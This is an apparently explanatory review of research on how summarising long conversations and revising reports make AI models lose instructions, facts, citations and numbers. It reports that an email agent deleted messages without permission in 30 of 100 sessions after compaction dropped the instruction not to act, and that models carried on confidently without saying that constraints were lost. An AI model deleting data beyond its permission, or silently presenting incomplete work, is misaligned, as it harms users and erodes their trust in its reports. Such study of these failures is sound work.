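It is encouraging that Claude invented nothing, but this result probably depends on how the user asks. Claude could say that it didn't know, whereas in the test with web addresses Opus 4.8 could answer only yes or no, so it had to guess. A question that assumes the model knows the answer, such as "What was the sample size again?", could also lead a model to guess.

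### Facts in real conversations

Lists of random numbers are an extreme case. *LANTERN* (Subramani, 2026) used a model to extract 1,894 checkable facts from 94 real conversations between people and chatbots, each at least 20 turns long. 63.1% of the facts were still recoverable when extracts from the conversation were cut to 6,000 characters.

The 63.1% survival figure is a baseline for comparison with Subramani's memory system. It comes from joining short extracts, newest first, so an ordinary AI-written summary might do better or worse. The paper also reports that one compaction loses more than half of all specific facts, which doesn't fit well with 63.1% surviving. The extracts preserved 73% of decisions, 60% of names and other entities, and only 5 of 12 measurements. Twelve measurements are far too few to estimate a rate, but their lower survival is what we would expect from the counting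 argument.

### Summaries of summaries

A second round of summarising can't restore what the first one dropped. If each round kept the same share r of the facts, the share left after k rounds would be rᵏ, so losing 10% per round would leave 73% after three rounds and 35% after ten.

Zahn and Chana tested this with project constraints instead of figures. They scattered 20 of them through an 88-turn conversation and mentioned each only once. All differed from what a model would normally assume, such as a limit of 7 retries where 3 is usual. The results are averages over five runs:

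| Rounds of compaction | Total compression | Constraints kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 100% |
| 1 | 9× | 91% |
| 2 | 17× | 62% |
| 3 | 31× | 46% |

The second round of summarisation removed about a third of what the first had left. Some of this loss was unavoidable: if the ratios refer to the original 23,000 characters, the last summary was about 740 characters long, while 20 constraints in the wording the paper quotes would need about 1,100.

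The model gave no warning that anything was missing. Zahn and Chana report that it carried on confidently with the usual defaults, although they don't count how often. In the test with drug facts, by contrast, a direct question about a missing value got an honest reply. But users rarely ask whether the assistant still remembers an instruction. If the lost instruction in a literature review were "cite the journal version, not the preprint", the user would discover the loss only by noticing preprints in the reference list.

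Salle and colleagues gave coding agents three rules against cheating, stated once at the start. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth, even though the instructions for writing summaries included keeping constraints. The choice of model made a large difference, with Claude Opus 4.6 dropping 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

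*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an AI agent reviewed an inbox and suggested emails to delete, with the instruction not to act until the user said so. Before compaction, when older turns are summarised, the agent deleted nothing without permission. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction.

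In Wang and colleagues' larger tests, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Salle and colleagues found a much higher figure, 81%, in 44 real coding sessions with Claude Code, though a second judge model put it at about 75%. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller open models, and they built their chat transcripts by joining about 128 unrelated conversations, so an instruction from the beginning could reasonably seem to no longer apply. Length also mattered. In one setting, summaries of 10,000-token transcripts kept about 90% of the instructions. The 81% figure is probably the better guide for someone using a leading assistant, but it still means that summaries lose about one instruction in five.

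After compaction, OpenAI's Codex shows users a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

One alternative is never to summarise a summary. Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *CliffCompaction*, argue that a mostly correct summary is risky because the model proceeds as if it were complete and doesn't reopen the files. Their method copies short excerpts word for word, deletes long tool outputs but keeps the commands that produced them, and discards the previous compaction. On a set of command-line tasks, Kimi K2.6 solved 61.4% with this method and a 16,000-token limit, compared with 55.5% using ordinary summaries at the same limit and 59.2% with no compaction. The method was also the cheapest, at $0.19 per task, compared with $0.26 for ordinary summaries and $0.40 for no compaction.

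The agent keeps only its original task and the most recent stretch of work. That suits programming, where an agent can run an old command again. But in a research chat, a paper the user pasted at turn 5 would be gone after the second compaction.

### Why many tasks hardly suffer

Despite these losses, compaction often barely affects performance on long tasks. Salle and colleagues had agents reproduce research papers, rebuild programs and train small models, and varied the threshold that triggered compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed, even though GPT-5.4 went through about 15 compactions per run at the lowest threshold.

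There were exceptions. GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the paper-reproduction tasks fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 when compaction came early. GPT-5.4's score on the same tasks fell from 0.59 to 0.43 when a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote its summaries, but that change did not affect Opus 4.6.

Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, limited the transcript to between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens. Across six sets of long tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored from 3.7 points worse to 5.6 points better than with its full history, and GPT 5.6 Sol from 3.3 points worse to 4.4 points better. Even compacting after every action changed scores little. On a standard set of programming problems, Opus went from 70.0% to 70.2% and GPT from 84.4% to 82.4%.

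These results are compatible with the losses above because the tests measure different things. A coding agent's work is stored in files, so if the summary omits a detail of the program, the agent can read the program again. The final score depends on whether the program works. Belcak and colleagues also repeated the original task word for word after each compaction, so compaction couldn't lose it. Zahn and Chana instead deleted the only copy of 2,000 facts, then asked for a random sample of them.

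Summaries also lose less when the summariser can predict what the agent will need next. Salle and colleagues found that summaries of real coding sessions lost 6% of the user's requirements for what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The agent's next step usually depends on the requirements for what to build. When a conversation contains 2,000 values, a summariser can't predict which one the user will ask about an hour later.

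Research questions differ in how much of the input they depend on. Salle and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a GPT-5 agent with compaction scored 70.5 on a set of web-research questions but 0.1 on a task whose answers depend on almost every line of the input. Finding the year a trial ended is like the first task, while comparing the effect sizes in 40 trials is more like the second.

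Of Belcak and colleagues' tests, FRAMES is the closest to a literature review, since each question needs facts from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles. Both models lost accuracy at every setting, Opus by 1.3 to 3.7 points and GPT by 1.5 to 3.3. These losses are small, but the test scores only the final answer, so an agent could get full marks even if it had forgotten which article each fact came from.

Belcak and colleagues accept that a summary of fixed length must eventually lose information as the record grows. In their example, an agent tosses a coin many times and later has to report the result of one particular toss, which the summary may no longer contain. They propose keeping the complete record outside the transcript and letting the agent search it. By that argument, the model doesn't need the whole history in its context as long as it can look up the original.

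### Keeping facts outside the transcript

The simplest version leaves documents as files and lets the model open the parts it needs. Belcak and colleagues compared this with putting whole documents in the prompt, using seven sets of questions about long texts. With files, Opus 4.5 scored between 0.4 points lower and 40 points higher, and GPT 5.6 Sol scored 1 to 31 points higher. Opus's largest gains probably reflect documents that didn't fit in its context window.

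Keeping a full record doesn't always help. Salle and colleagues saved the full transcript to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. Scores didn't improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the paper-reproduction tasks fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Those tasks seldom require old messages, so the result is weak evidence about whether a saved transcript would help a user who wants a citation back.

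Subramani's LANTERN does the searching automatically. It saves a shortened copy of every turn, and after compaction it ranks the saved turns in four ways: by similarity of meaning, by full-text search, by shared keywords, and by a measure of importance that favours recent and often-used entries. It then combines the rankings:

score = Σ 1 / (60 + rank)

The sum covers all four lists, so a turn near the top of several ranks above a turn near the top of only one. LANTERN puts the best matches back into the transcript, up to 6,000 characters.

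This raised the share of recoverable facts from 63.1% to 76.3%, or to 78.3% if a model also reordered the results. Saving a turn takes under 25 milliseconds and about 2 kilobytes, with no calls to a language model. In a test on 46 of the conversations, LANTERN recovered 37% of the facts with 2,000 characters of space for restored text and 73% with 6,000.

The benefit to users was smaller. Four models answered questions about the old turns correctly 36% of the time without LANTERN and 45% with it. The main score counts a fact as recovered if it appears anywhere in the restored text, whether or not a model then uses it.

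Wang and colleagues preserved more than 90% of instructions by having a separate model collect them and attach them to each summary. Telling the summariser to look out for instructions preserved under 40% in the chat test. Restating an instruction after compaction didn't guarantee that the model would follow it. In the inbox test, doing so reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13.

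Zahn and Chana propose storing each fact as a separate record with a subject, a property, a value and a source. When the user asks a question, a small model picks out the subject and property, the software turns them into a key, and a database returns the matching record. A larger model then writes the answer. Compaction can't damage the records because they are never part of the transcript.

| Test | Facts in the transcript | Separate records |
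|---|---|---|
| One fact, 7,000 stored | 100% | 100% |
| One fact, 10,000 stored | Too long to run | 100% |
| Two facts combined, 500 stored | 6 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Cost per question, 7,000 stored | $0.57 | $0.002 |

Loading the records costs another $0.36 per 1,000 facts if a model has to extract them from text. The gap in cost per question is probably overstated, since $0.57 is the cost when the user pays full price to process the whole list every time. Providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed, and for the two models Belcak and colleagues tested, they charge a tenth of the usual price. At that rate the list would cost about $0.06 per question, which is still around 25 times as much as the records.

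The system found the right record only 80% of the time when questions used unusual phrasing, such as "Ki value of Erlotinib against EGFR" for a property stored as "Ki for EGFR inhibition".

Ordinary search also scored 100% with up to 10,000 facts, so most users wouldn't need special keys. It failed when entries were almost identical, as many are in literature reviews. Zahn and Chana wrote groups of sentences about trials of the same drug that differed only in details such as year, phase and result, and similarity search ranked the right sentence first just 20% of the time.

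The key in the proposed records includes the subject and the property but not the source. If two papers report different rates for the same side effect of the same drug, the second rate could overwrite the first. This problem doesn't arise in the drug-binding test, because each combination of subject and property there has exactly one value. A version for research would need to include the source in the key.

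The main tests also started from clean, correct facts, and Zahn and Chana leave extracting facts from ordinary conversations to future work. If a model records 12.4% as 14.2%, the database will return 14.2% every time, with the right paper as its source.

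## What happens to citations when a report is revised

Compaction harms citations by removing their sources from the text the model reads. Revising a report can harm them even when the full text is still in the transcript, because most deep research agents rewrite the whole report instead of editing it. They have to reproduce every claim, figure and link, including those in sections the user was happy with. A model can also corrupt a document it edits with no conversation history, so long conversations aren't the only cause.

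Small error rates add up over many citations and repeated revisions. Suppose a report has 60 citations and the agent reproduces each one correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 60 are still correct after one revision is 55% (0.99⁶⁰), and after three it is 16%. Numbered references add another risk. If the agent inserts a new source as number 3, the old number 3 becomes 4, and every source after it also moves down by one. An agent that updates the list but not the text would leave every existing citation numbered 3 or higher pointing to the wrong source.

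The agent may also no longer have the pages it read for the first draft. In the two main studies of revision, the researchers gave it the question, its earlier work and the user's feedback. To keep a citation, the agent had to copy it from the old report or find the source again.

### Five agents and three kinds of request

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, LangChain's Open Deep Research (running mostly on GPT-4.1-mini), Tongyi Deep Research and DR Tulu. The tests used 266 research questions from three existing collections, each with a list of criteria for a good answer.

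Each agent wrote a report and then received one of three kinds of message:

- A content request asks the agent to add something missing or correct something already there. The researchers picked a criterion the report had failed, and GPT-4.1-mini turned it into a remark a user might make, such as asking a report on a cancer protein to cover its effect on other genes.
- A format request asks for a change in presentation, such as a glossary or more varied sentence lengths, and should leave the content alone.
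- A reflection request is always the same: "Please reflect on your current report and revise it."

A content request can object to something in the report, such as misinformation. Format and reflection requests don't dispute any claim, so any damage that follows them comes from the revision itself rather than from giving in to an objection.

### What the four measures count

To score citations, GPT-4.1-mini splits the report into single claims and notes any links attached to each. The software fetches the linked pages, a smaller model shortens them, and GPT-4.1-mini judges whether they support the claim. If E is the set of all claims, E_cited the claims with at least one link, and S the claims their sources support, then:

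- Citation faithfulness = |S| / |E_cited|
- Claim groundedness = |S| / |E|

Suppose a report makes 50 claims and cites sources for 30 of them, and the sources support 24. Its faithfulness (the share of cited claims that their sources support) is 80%, and its groundedness (the share of all claims that cited sources support) is 48%. If a revision then removes the links from 15 of the cited claims, including the six unsupported ones, the sources support all 15 claims that are still cited. Faithfulness rises to 100%, but groundedness falls to 30%. Scoring an agent on faithfulness alone can therefore reward it for deleting citations.

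As in HalluHard, a claim can fail on both measures and still be true. Faithfulness counts both a dead link and a real page with different content as lack of support, so it doesn't separate reference failures from content failures.

The other two measures cover the report's content. A judge model gives each criterion a score s of 0, 0.5 or 1, for no, partial or full coverage. At turn t:

- Incorporation rate = requested criteria with sₜ = 1 / all requested criteria
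- Break rate = criteria with sₜ₋₁ > 0 and sₜ < sₜ₋₁ / criteria with sₜ₋₁ > 0

If a report covers 20 criteria and the revision drops three and weakens one, the break rate is 4/20, or 20%. For format requests, incorporation is a yes-or-no measure of whether the agent did what the user asked. Scoring is reversed for criteria that describe things a report should avoid.

### Requests carried out, other content damaged

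The agents carried out more than 90% of requests, except that Perplexity's followed only 85.5% of format requests. But they also damaged content that nobody had asked them to change. These are the break rates after one revision, in percent:

| Agent | Reflection | Content | Format | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.9 | 29.7 | 14.8 | 19.8 |
| Perplexity | 20.5 | 34.3 | 27.8 | 27.5 |
| LangChain | 8.5 | 38.6 | 23.9 | 23.7 |
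| Tongyi | 9.9 | 31.5 | 23.2 | 21.5 |
| DR Tulu | 11.4 | 23.5 | 14.0 | 16.3 |

Chen and colleagues summarise these results as damage to 16–28% of earlier content and citation quality. The range matches the last column, which covers only the content criteria, so it isn't the share of citations that went wrong.

In one example, a user asked for more varied sentence lengths in an article about the company Palantir, and the new version left out the original's last paragraph.

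Some of the losses could be chance, because the break rate doesn't count gains. The judge could also score the same content differently on a second reading, but this probably explains little of the damage. Two of the researchers reviewed 60 of its verdicts, on 30 criteria it had marked as broken, and agreed with 95.8% of them. More importantly, total coverage fell in most of the tests, so the agents usually lost more than they added.

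### How citation faithfulness changed

The table shows citation faithfulness in the first report and the change, in percentage points, after one revision. The figures are simple averages over the three collections of questions. Tongyi's agent is omitted because it isn't trained to cite sources.

| Agent | First report | Reflection | Content | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 69.1% | −6.6 | −14.5 | −14.4 |
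| Perplexity | 74.5% | −61.3 | −19.5 | −33.8 |
| LangChain | 76.4% | −5.5 | −6.9 | −3.6 |
| DR Tulu | 69.0% | −4.1 | −4.8 | −2.3 |

For OpenAI's agent, a request to change formatting did as much harm as a request for new content. DR Tulu's results after format requests ranged from a 5.7-point fall in one collection to a 1.0-point rise in another. The smallest changes may be noise, since the published significance tests cover only content.

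The appendix gives the average number of claims per report, which helps explain the declines. These are the counts before and after a content request:

| Agent | All claims | Claims with a citation | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 64.0 → 55.5 | 29.3 → 23.0 | 20.6 → 11.4 |
| Perplexity | 153.1 → 145.7 | 125.8 → 118.1 | 96.4 → 67.0 |
| LangChain | 62.0 → 63.6 | 35.7 → 30.2 | 27.3 → 21.2 |
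| DR Tulu | 84.5 → 87.3 | 62.9 → 65.8 | 43.0 → 42.4 |

OpenAI's agent removed about a fifth of its cited claims, but the number of supported claims fell by 45%, so a larger share of the remaining citations was bad. Perplexity's agent kept almost all its cited claims, but 30% fewer were supported. A reader comparing its two versions would see about as many links in each and no sign that fewer claims had support.

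After reflection requests, LangChain's agent added about 11 claims per report, but only 5 of them had a citation and fewer than 2 had support. DR Tulu's counts barely changed for all three kinds of request.

In one example, a passage about the DeepSeek models had seven citation markers and drew on a list of 34 sources. After the user asked for more about the model's creative abilities, the new passage had no markers and the list had 20 sources. A list of sources at the end can still make such a report look well referenced, but the reader can't tell which source supports which claim.

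### When a report has no citations left

After a reflection request, 68% of the reports from Perplexity's agent contained no citations, compared with 21% after a format request. Chen and colleagues don't explain why.

Faithfulness is undefined for a report with no citations, because the formula becomes 0/0. The paper doesn't give a rule for this case, but these reports probably scored zero. The revised reports averaged 24.8 cited claims, of which 9.4 (38%) were supported. If the 32% of reports that still had citations scored about 38% and the rest scored zero, average faithfulness would be 12%, close to the published average of about 13% after reflection.

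On that reading, missing citations account for about 50 of the 61 points lost. The rest come from reports that kept some citations, where the supported share fell from about 75% to about 40%.

The drop of 61 points therefore doesn't mean that most of the citations became false. Readers can't check facts with a report that has no links, but they can easily see that the links are missing. The smaller drop after content requests may do more harm, because most of those reports still had plenty of links, which makes the problem harder to notice.

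### More revisions and stronger models

Chen and colleagues extended the test to four turns on 75 of the questions. With content requests, citation faithfulness and groundedness declined over the turns for every agent that cites sources. They also declined with repeated reflection requests.

The agents also undid their own earlier improvements. Perplexity's agent satisfied 90% of the requests at turn 2, but by turn 4 only 66% of all the requests so far were still satisfied, although the earlier feedback remained in the transcript. For three of the five agents, however, the average break rate fell from 33% to 21%.

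When one message asked for several additions, agents covered more of the criteria and damaged less of the existing content than when the requests came separately. Grouping requests also means fewer rewrites, so a user with five corrections should probably send them together.

A stronger model may not solve the problem. The researchers tested OpenAI's larger o3-deep-research on ten questions, and its faithfulness fell by 21.7 points after reflection, 14.3 after format requests and 4.6 after content requests. Ten questions are too few for reliable estimates, and the model is now old.

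### An edit plan and a separate reviser

The researchers tested two ways to limit the damage. In the first, GPT-4.1 turned the user's message into a list of deletions, insertions and modifications, each tied to a short quotation from the report. The agent had orders to make only those changes. In the second, a different model, Qwen3-30B, revised the report with the help of web search. The break rates below are in percent, and the changes in faithfulness are in points:

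| Agent and request | Break rate: no fix | Edit plan | Reviser | Faithfulness: no fix | Edit plan | Reviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, content | 29.6 | 16.1 | 10.7 | −22.2 | −26.3 | −30.4 |
| OpenAI, format | 19.1 | 14.5 | 16.8 | −19.9 | −31.7 | −16.3 |
| DR Tulu, content | 25.6 | 14.1 | 9.5 | −4.1 | +1.3 | −8.4 |
| DR Tulu, format | 13.1 | 12.1 | 12.6 | −1.8 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

The reviser and the edit plan both protected content, especially after content requests, where the reviser cut the break rate by almost two-thirds. They did not protect citations as consistently. With OpenAI's agent, the reviser preserved the most content after content requests but had the worst effect on citation faithfulness. The edit plan slightly improved DR Tulu's citations.

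The reviser did serious damage in the last row, where DR Tulu's citations stayed about as faithful as before but far fewer claims had one. Faithfulness fell by only 1.4 points, while groundedness fell by 20.1 points, from 53.2% to 33.1%. Groundedness equals faithfulness multiplied by the share of claims that have a citation, so that share must have fallen from roughly 77% to 49%.

One likely reason for these results is that both fixes still end with a model writing out the entire report. The instructions tell it to make local changes, but no software enforces this, and the published instructions don't mention citations. An agent can satisfy the content criterion by keeping a finding and still drop the link to its source.

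### Guidance on how to do the research

Better feedback can improve a report's sourcing even though the agent rewrites the report. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents advice on their research method instead of asking for particular facts. They ran GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in LangChain's agent on 50 research tasks from DRACO, a collection with criteria written by experts.

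After each report, another model looked for patterns in the criteria the report had met and failed, then wrote advice on two or three themes. For a question about the finances of the exchange operator CME Group, the advice was to use quarterly filings instead of full-year summaries. Each agent revised its report twice.

| Model | Citation quality: version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Satisfied criteria lost, 2 to 3 | Links kept, 2 to 3 |
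|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 40.9 | 51.2 | 58.9 | 18.6% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.1 | 55.3 | 58.1 | 23.6% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.7 | 68.9 | 69.8 | 9.0% | 54% |

The citation scores rose at every step, which seems to contradict Chen and colleagues. Both studies include LangChain's agent with GPT-4.1-mini. Its faithfulness fell by 7 points after a content request in one study, while its citation quality rose by 10 points in the other.

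The faithfulness score measures whether each cited claim matches the linked page, while DRACO's citation score uses a checklist of about five items per task to assess whether the report relies on appropriate sources. An agent can improve its citation quality by replacing a data aggregator with an official filing and still misreport the filing. An agent that accurately quotes a poor website would score high on faithfulness but might score badly on the checklist.

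The feedback also differed, since advice to consult better sources calls for better citations and a request for one missing fact or a glossary doesn't. When Sabharwal and colleagues asked the agents only to reflect, the citation score rose by about 3 points for each GPT model and fell by 5 for DeepSeek.

The fifth column of the table covers all criteria, including facts, analysis and presentation. GPT-4.1's third version of the report met 219 new criteria but no longer met 281 others, and its overall score fell by 5 points. On citations alone, it gained 26 criteria and lost 29, but its citation score still rose because some criteria carry more weight than others.

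The last column may matter most to someone who checks sources. GPT-4.1 kept only 27% of its links between the second and third versions, or roughly 9 of 32. The new links may well be good, but a user who had verified the second version would have to redo most of the checking. All three models had instructions to revise while "retaining everything else from your previous report that remains valid".

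Revision also removed correct figures. In the CME Group report, the first version had the correct net income for the first quarter of 2024, but the revision replaced it with a wrong figure. The revision also dropped a $500 million note due in 2028 from the company's list of debts, even though the feedback was to make the list complete.

Sabharwal and colleagues attribute the losses to rewriting the whole report. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reused the most text and links and lost the fewest criteria, which fits their explanation. GPT-4.1 kept under 2% of the five-word sequences in its previous report, so it was practically writing a new one. But with only three models, other differences could be responsible, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash running about four times as many searches for its first report. A stronger test would compare the same model rewriting the report and editing it in place.

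### Agents that change only part of the text

They also say that all current research agents rewrite the whole report, but at least one newer system does not. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent from the company Meituan in which separate researchers write the sections. One editor reads the assembled draft and lists the changes it needs, and others revise only the sections assigned to them.

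After three rounds of editing, the average score rose from 55.9 to 58.4 on one set of research tasks and stayed at about 86 on another, so repeated editing doesn't have to make a report worse. But the editors received excerpts from the sources and instructions to check facts, so these results can't be attributed to local editing alone. They also revised the agent's own draft, without requests from a user.

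These scores cover overall quality, and the report doesn't compare citation faithfulness before and after editing. One edit weakened the attribution of figures in a report on universal basic income, which then no longer met a citation criterion. Another edit corrected a study's location from "Arab Region" to Jordan and its size from 3,348 participants to 330.

Zhu and colleagues also tested OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's research agents with much newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but only on reports written from a single prompt. The results don't show whether those agents now preserve citations when they revise.

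A model that rewrites only one section can still damage the citations within it. *ReadingMachine*, a system for summarising large document collections, lost citations this way. It added overlooked findings to its summaries in batches, and rewrote the whole summary of a theme each time. According to *ReadingMachine* (2026), about a third of all citations were missing from the final paper.

The developers then gave the model a list of the missing citations, along with the findings they supported, and told it to put them back. It restored only about a third of them, which would leave around 22% of all citations missing. The developers attribute this to models learning to write readable paragraphs, which rarely contain long strings of references. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

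Revisions were more successful when the model quoted the sentence that needed a citation and supplied a replacement, instead of rewriting the summary. Ordinary software then made the swap, leaving everything outside that sentence unchanged. Some citations still went missing, apparently because the model sometimes misquoted the sentence and the software couldn't find it.

*PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) describes a tool that lets a model replace up to 40 consecutive lines of a scientific paper. The tool accepts an edit only if the document still compiles, every citation refers to a known source, and every reported number appears in the experiment's records. Otherwise it restores the previous version.

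Yang compared the tool with section rewriting on 24 very short papers, each with eight planted faults, using a script instead of a real model to make both sets of changes. The rewrite changed an unrelated "12 layers" to "16 layers" in all 192 cases, and the tool never did. Yang had written the script to introduce that error, so the comparison doesn't show how often a real model would.

Tests with real models are more informative. The tool accepted 75% of edits from Qwen3.7-plus. It rejected the rest because the model tried to delete lines by replacing them with nothing, which the tool doesn't allow. After Yang told the model how to delete a line, the tool accepted every edit. With the same instructions, it accepted 87.5% of edits from a second model, Kimi K2.6. In normal use, the tool falls back on rewriting the whole section when an edit fails, which brings back the original risk. Nobody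 has tested the tool on papers of normal length. Yang works for the company that uses it in its product.

No invented citation got past the check, but one incorrect citation did. In one of the 24 cases where the planted fault was an invented citation, Qwen turned a reference failure into a content failure by replacing the citation with a real source from the same paper's bibliography. That source belonged to a sentence about the model's design, but Qwen attached it to a sentence about accuracy.

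## How numbers and data change under repeated editing

A model that rewrites a report has to write out every figure and table again. It generates each number as a likely continuation of the text, whereas ordinary software copies a file digit for digit. A request for smoother wording can therefore leave a table with a wrong digit, a missing row or a value in the wrong place. Summaries of old turns lose figures because they are too short to hold them all, but these errors can occur even when the model has the full original and enough room to reproduce it. The break rates for revised reports don't measure this damage well, because a report can cover every topic and still contain wrong numbers.

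### Copying digits

In ordinary prose, grammar and meaning limit which word can come next. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* that digits are much less constrained. The sentence "12.4% of patients had the side effect" would look just as normal with a 7 in place of the 4. Models also split long numbers into several pieces, and each piece is another chance for a mistake.

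As with citations, small error rates add up. A model that copies each number correctly 99.9% of the time has a 90% chance of copying a list of 100 numbers without error, and a 61% chance with a list of 500.

Haque and colleagues gave 11 open models lists of 100, 300 or 500 numbers and asked them to write Python code containing every number. The numbers had 28 digits each, such as 56745205.12641613782888039275, far more than a research paper would normally print. 44% of runs reproduced all 100 numbers with one version of the prompt, and 39% did with another. No run reproduced all 300 or all 500.

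Wrong digits probably explain only part of that collapse. The best runs of the strongest model, gpt-oss-120b, contained 269 of the 300 numbers and 271 of the 500. The best runs of the smaller version contained 265 and 259. Because each model reached nearly the same count on both lists, the cause looks like a limit on output length, which Haque and colleagues suspect but couldn't confirm. In over half of the runs with 500 numbers, the output contained none of them, which a user would notice much sooner than a changed digit.

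Copying errors are rare when the task is short. gpt-oss-120b made no mistakes on the lists of 100. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) checked 2,700 answers to maths problems with enlarged numbers and found nine copying errors, all by small models.

### Missing rows, misplaced values and converted units

*When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) sorts errors in using tables into wrongly copied values and omissions. Omissions occur because a language model has to work out its position in the table from the text it has written so far, whereas an ordinary program counts the rows it has copied. If two rows start the same way, the model may continue from the wrong one and skip the rows in between. If it skips a single cell, the later values in that row may all move one place to the left.

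*The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* describes a four-turn conversation in which an assistant extracted data on drugs and proteins. By the third turn, some drug–protein pairs were missing. By the end, the assistant had also matched values to the wrong items and left out some data completely. The guide contrasts this with a single prompt with explicit instructions.

One example shows that such errors can happen, but it gives almost no information about how often they do. The example is an illustration rather than a random sample, and even in a random sample, one failure in one attempt would be compatible with any failure rate from 2.5% to 100%. The single prompt had different instructions and fewer turns, and either could explain a better result.

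In another test from the same guide, Gemini 3.1 Pro received a document combining two unrelated papers, then a question about how its sections were connected. It identified the mismatch in three of five conversations, so someone who ran the test only once could have reported either result.

Converting a figure between units adds a chance of arithmetic error, and rounding can lose information even when the arithmetic is correct. At an invented exchange rate of €0.90 to the dollar, $19.95 comes to €17.955, which rounds to €17.96, and converting that back gives $19.96. At this rate there are only nine amounts in euro cents for every ten in dollar cents, so at least one dollar amount in ten can't be recovered by converting back. Repeating the conversion at the same rate causes no further change, because $19.96 comes back as $19.96.

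### Edits that should cancel out

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) uses round trips like this in a test called DELEGATE-52. Every edit is paired with an instruction that reverses it. A perfect model would end up with the original document, so the researchers can measure damage without writing a correct answer for each edit.

The test covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation. It has 310 sets of real documents, most with five to ten possible edits. The main documents are about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and the model also receives some related files that it doesn't need. Each of the 19 models made 20 edits per document, in ten round trips.

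One of the documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. A round trip with it has three steps:

1. The model receives the ledger and splits it into separate files, one for each category of expense.
2. In a new session, the model receives those files and merges them into one ledger in date order.
3. Software compares the merged ledger with the original.

The comparison can detect a missing payment or a changed amount. It may miss a payment that the model put in the wrong category, because merging the files can return that payment to its original place. A good score therefore shows that the content survived, but the split may still have been wrong.

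The next round trip starts from the merged ledger, including any errors, and uses a different edit, such as converting the amounts to euros. If a payment of $1,240 has become $1,420, nothing in the new session shows that it changed. Laban and colleagues allow only edits that a perfect model could reverse without loss, so unavoidable rounding like that in the invented example shouldn't explain their results.

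### Scoring a recipe

If a recipe's 200 g of butter becomes 800 g, only one character has changed, and an ordinary text comparison would hardly register it. Laban and colleagues therefore wrote software for each domain that breaks a document into its parts and compares their meaning. For recipes, the score is:

score = 0.4 × ingredients + 0.4 × steps + 0.2 × tips

Changing 200 g to 0.2 kg or reordering the ingredients does not lower the ingredients score, but changing 200 g to 800 g does.

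Suppose a recipe has ten equally weighted ingredients, and the butter no longer earns credit but everything else is right. The ingredients score is 0.9 and the total is 0.96. With only four ingredients, the total would be 0.90. Laban and colleagues write that such a change can affect the score severely, but in the longer recipe it lowers the total by 4 points out of 100, even though the cake would be ruined. Similarly, a document that loses 25 points doesn't necessarily have errors in a quarter of its figures.

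The researchers also tried GPT-5.4 as a judge in place of the specialized scoring software. Among documents that had kept roughly their original length, GPT-5.4's ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the software's scores.

### Scores after 20 edits

The three best models lost 25 points on average over 20 edits, and all 19 together lost about 50. The last column below shows what would have happened if every round trip had preserved the same share of the document as the first:

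| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | Constant compounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.6 |

For GPT-5.4, the calculation is 0.943¹⁰ = 0.556, since 20 edits make ten round trips.

All three models scored 9 to 18 points higher than this, so the damage slowed. One reason is that most documents have fewer than ten edits, so the later round trips reuse them. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 fell to 66.9 with varied edits but only to 87.1 when it repeated a single edit ten times. An edit may do most of its damage the first time, as with the payment that changed from $19.95 to $19.96 and then stayed there.

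Repetition can't fully explain the slowdown, which began before any edit had repeated. After four round trips, GPT-5.4 scored 82.0, while constant compounding predicts 79.1. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82.5 against a prediction of 78.7.

Differences between documents probably contribute too. Suppose half of the documents never change and the other half lose 11.4% of their remaining content in each round trip. The average after one round trip is 94.3, the same as GPT-5.4's. After ten it is 65, instead of the 56 that would result if every document lost 5.7% each time, because the documents that change have less content left to lose in each round trip.

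The score after two edits is therefore a poor guide to the score after 20. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after two edits, at 91.5 and 91.1, but scored 48.3 and 64.1 after 20. In a longer test, GPT-5.4's losses slowed but didn't stop. Its score was 58.7 after 100 edits and still falling, though it would have been about 5 if every edit had lowered it by the same proportion as the early ones.

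### A few large failures

Most round trips do little harm, but a few lose 10 points or more at once. These large failures account for at least four-fifths of the total loss for every model, so individual documents don't decline as steadily as the averages do. By the end of 20 edits, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's had included at least one such failure. Finding nothing wrong in the first few edits therefore gives a user limited grounds for trusting the later ones.

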